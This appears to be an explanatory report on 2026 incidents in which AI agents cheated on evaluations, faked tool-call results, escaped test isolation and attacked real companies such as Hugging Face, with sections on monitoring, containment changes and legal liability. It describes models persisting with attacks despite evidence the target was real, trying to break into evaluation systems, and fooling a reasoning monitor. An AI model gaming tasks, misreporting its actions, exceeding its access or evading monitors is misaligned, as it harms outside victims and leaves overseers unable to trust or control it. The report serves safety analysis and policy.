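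Cheating makes a capability score hard to interpret. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, ten of them by cheating. A tester who misses the cheating will report 60%, while one who counts those ten as failures will report 50%. But the agent might have solved some of the ten without cheating, so its real ability could be anywhere between the two scores. AISI says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI reads trajectories by hand before publishing its own scores and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated them.

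A score can also understate what a cheating agent can do. The agents that together broke into Hugging Face, a real company, were stuck on their assigned tasks, many of which were impossible. A tester who counted only the tasks they solved properly would have recorded failures.

Asking a model about its behaviour afterwards doesn't reliably expose cheating. In AISI's study, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often hadn't mentioned it in their reasoning. Even the record of what an agent did may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents in their sample had faked the results of some of their own tool calls. These fakes were small trials, and the preparations were visible in the records, but the researchers couldn't rule out more extensive ones.

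AISI's study also describes a model whose task had been made impossible by a configuration error. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, but failed. AISI now accepts that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

### Did the agents know the targets were real?

An agent that knowingly attacks a real company has done something much worse than one that mistakenly believes the company is imaginary, but the two can leave almost identical records. At first, Anthropic took its models' reasoning largely at face value. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had repeatedly written that the internet it saw was simulated.

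Anthropic withdrew that judgement in a later assessment. Its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so only three times, or in about 1% of its actions.

The researchers then reran the model from points before it had done any harm and changed the evidence it saw. At one of these points, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 said it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the exercise in roughly 45% of runs, about the same share as without the stronger signs. Only telling it outright that it was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the malicious software by its original route.

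This is good evidence that the model's stated belief did not drive its behaviour, but it doesn't prove that Mythos 5 knew the truth and lied. Anthropic found no sign that the model was aware of being dishonest. It calls the problem "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

The same experiments cast doubt on one of the more encouraging findings. In July, Anthropic reported that its newest model stopped its attack once it realised the target was real. When the researchers reran that model from earlier points, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped only by chance.

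Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident with simulated systems and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. Their lower rate is probably an improvement, but it doesn't show what they would do to a real company, and finding that out would mean testing them on real companies.

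### What testers have changed

AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is building finer controls over what agents can reach. It is also adding checks that every task can be solved by the intended route, and live monitoring that can block an action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets similar rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Before an evaluation, these organisations should have the model try to escape from the test environment, under close supervision and without internet access, so they can fix any weakness it finds.

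Solvable tasks matter in training too. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that it could pass by cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. These results also come from simulations, but they support the idea that a model can learn this persistence from badly built tasks.

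Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model it has no access. A false statement about the environment gave Claude a reason to think the real internet was fake. Clear limits help. AISI found that one added line sharply reduced Astra's attacks in simulation. But the effect may not last through a long run. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it of its limits immediately before a harmful step, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The run that led to the real incident lasted nearly 1,900 actions.

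Live monitoring is therefore the more important change, though monitors can also fail. Anthropic reports that its new blocking system reliably catches the behaviour seen in its incidents. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

In August, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

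Isolation failed again in September, when an OpenAI agent in training got out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection and reached another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI paused its most advanced training and had other agents attack the environment. Those agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with what Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* calls an "offline world" of stored web pages.

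OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, makes this arrangement standard. Frontier training runs without live internet access, the company's strongest models continually try to break the containment, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In July, the agents were active for days before anyone gave that order, so detection and the decision to stop are likely to take most of the response time.

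These measures make tests less realistic. A sealed test can't show what an attacker with internet access could do, and stored web pages can't replace live services and people. Isolation also can't be the only protection. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

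### Who is responsible for harm done during a test?

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The case is only weeks old, and OpenAI can argue that it had tested its isolation and that the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. But OpenAI accepts in its own report that some early signals should have led to a faster response, which helps the state's case.

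A legal claim would rest more naturally on foreseeability than on hacking law. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, largely concerns people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI meant to access Hugging Face's systems.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several organisations share a test. In the Irregular incidents, one company supplied an environment with an open connection, while another supplied the model, ran it without its cyber safeguards and told it there was no connection. Anthropic says it is making repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible way to fix the problems, but it doesn't determine who should compensate a victim.

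In Europe, the dispute is over whether the AI Act covers such tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think this exempts the incidents. The exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory, which doesn't fit an escape well. Another provision supports applying the Act, because it requires developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks from development as well as from use.

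The European Commission may soon test these arguments. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Penalties could make testers more careful, but they could also make them less willing to look for incidents. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions and learned of them only because the company searched its records. Wijk and colleagues admit they considered, while drafting their report, whether it might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators. Regulators could reduce this reluctance by treating a company that finds and promptly reports an incident more leniently than one that waits for the victim to notice.
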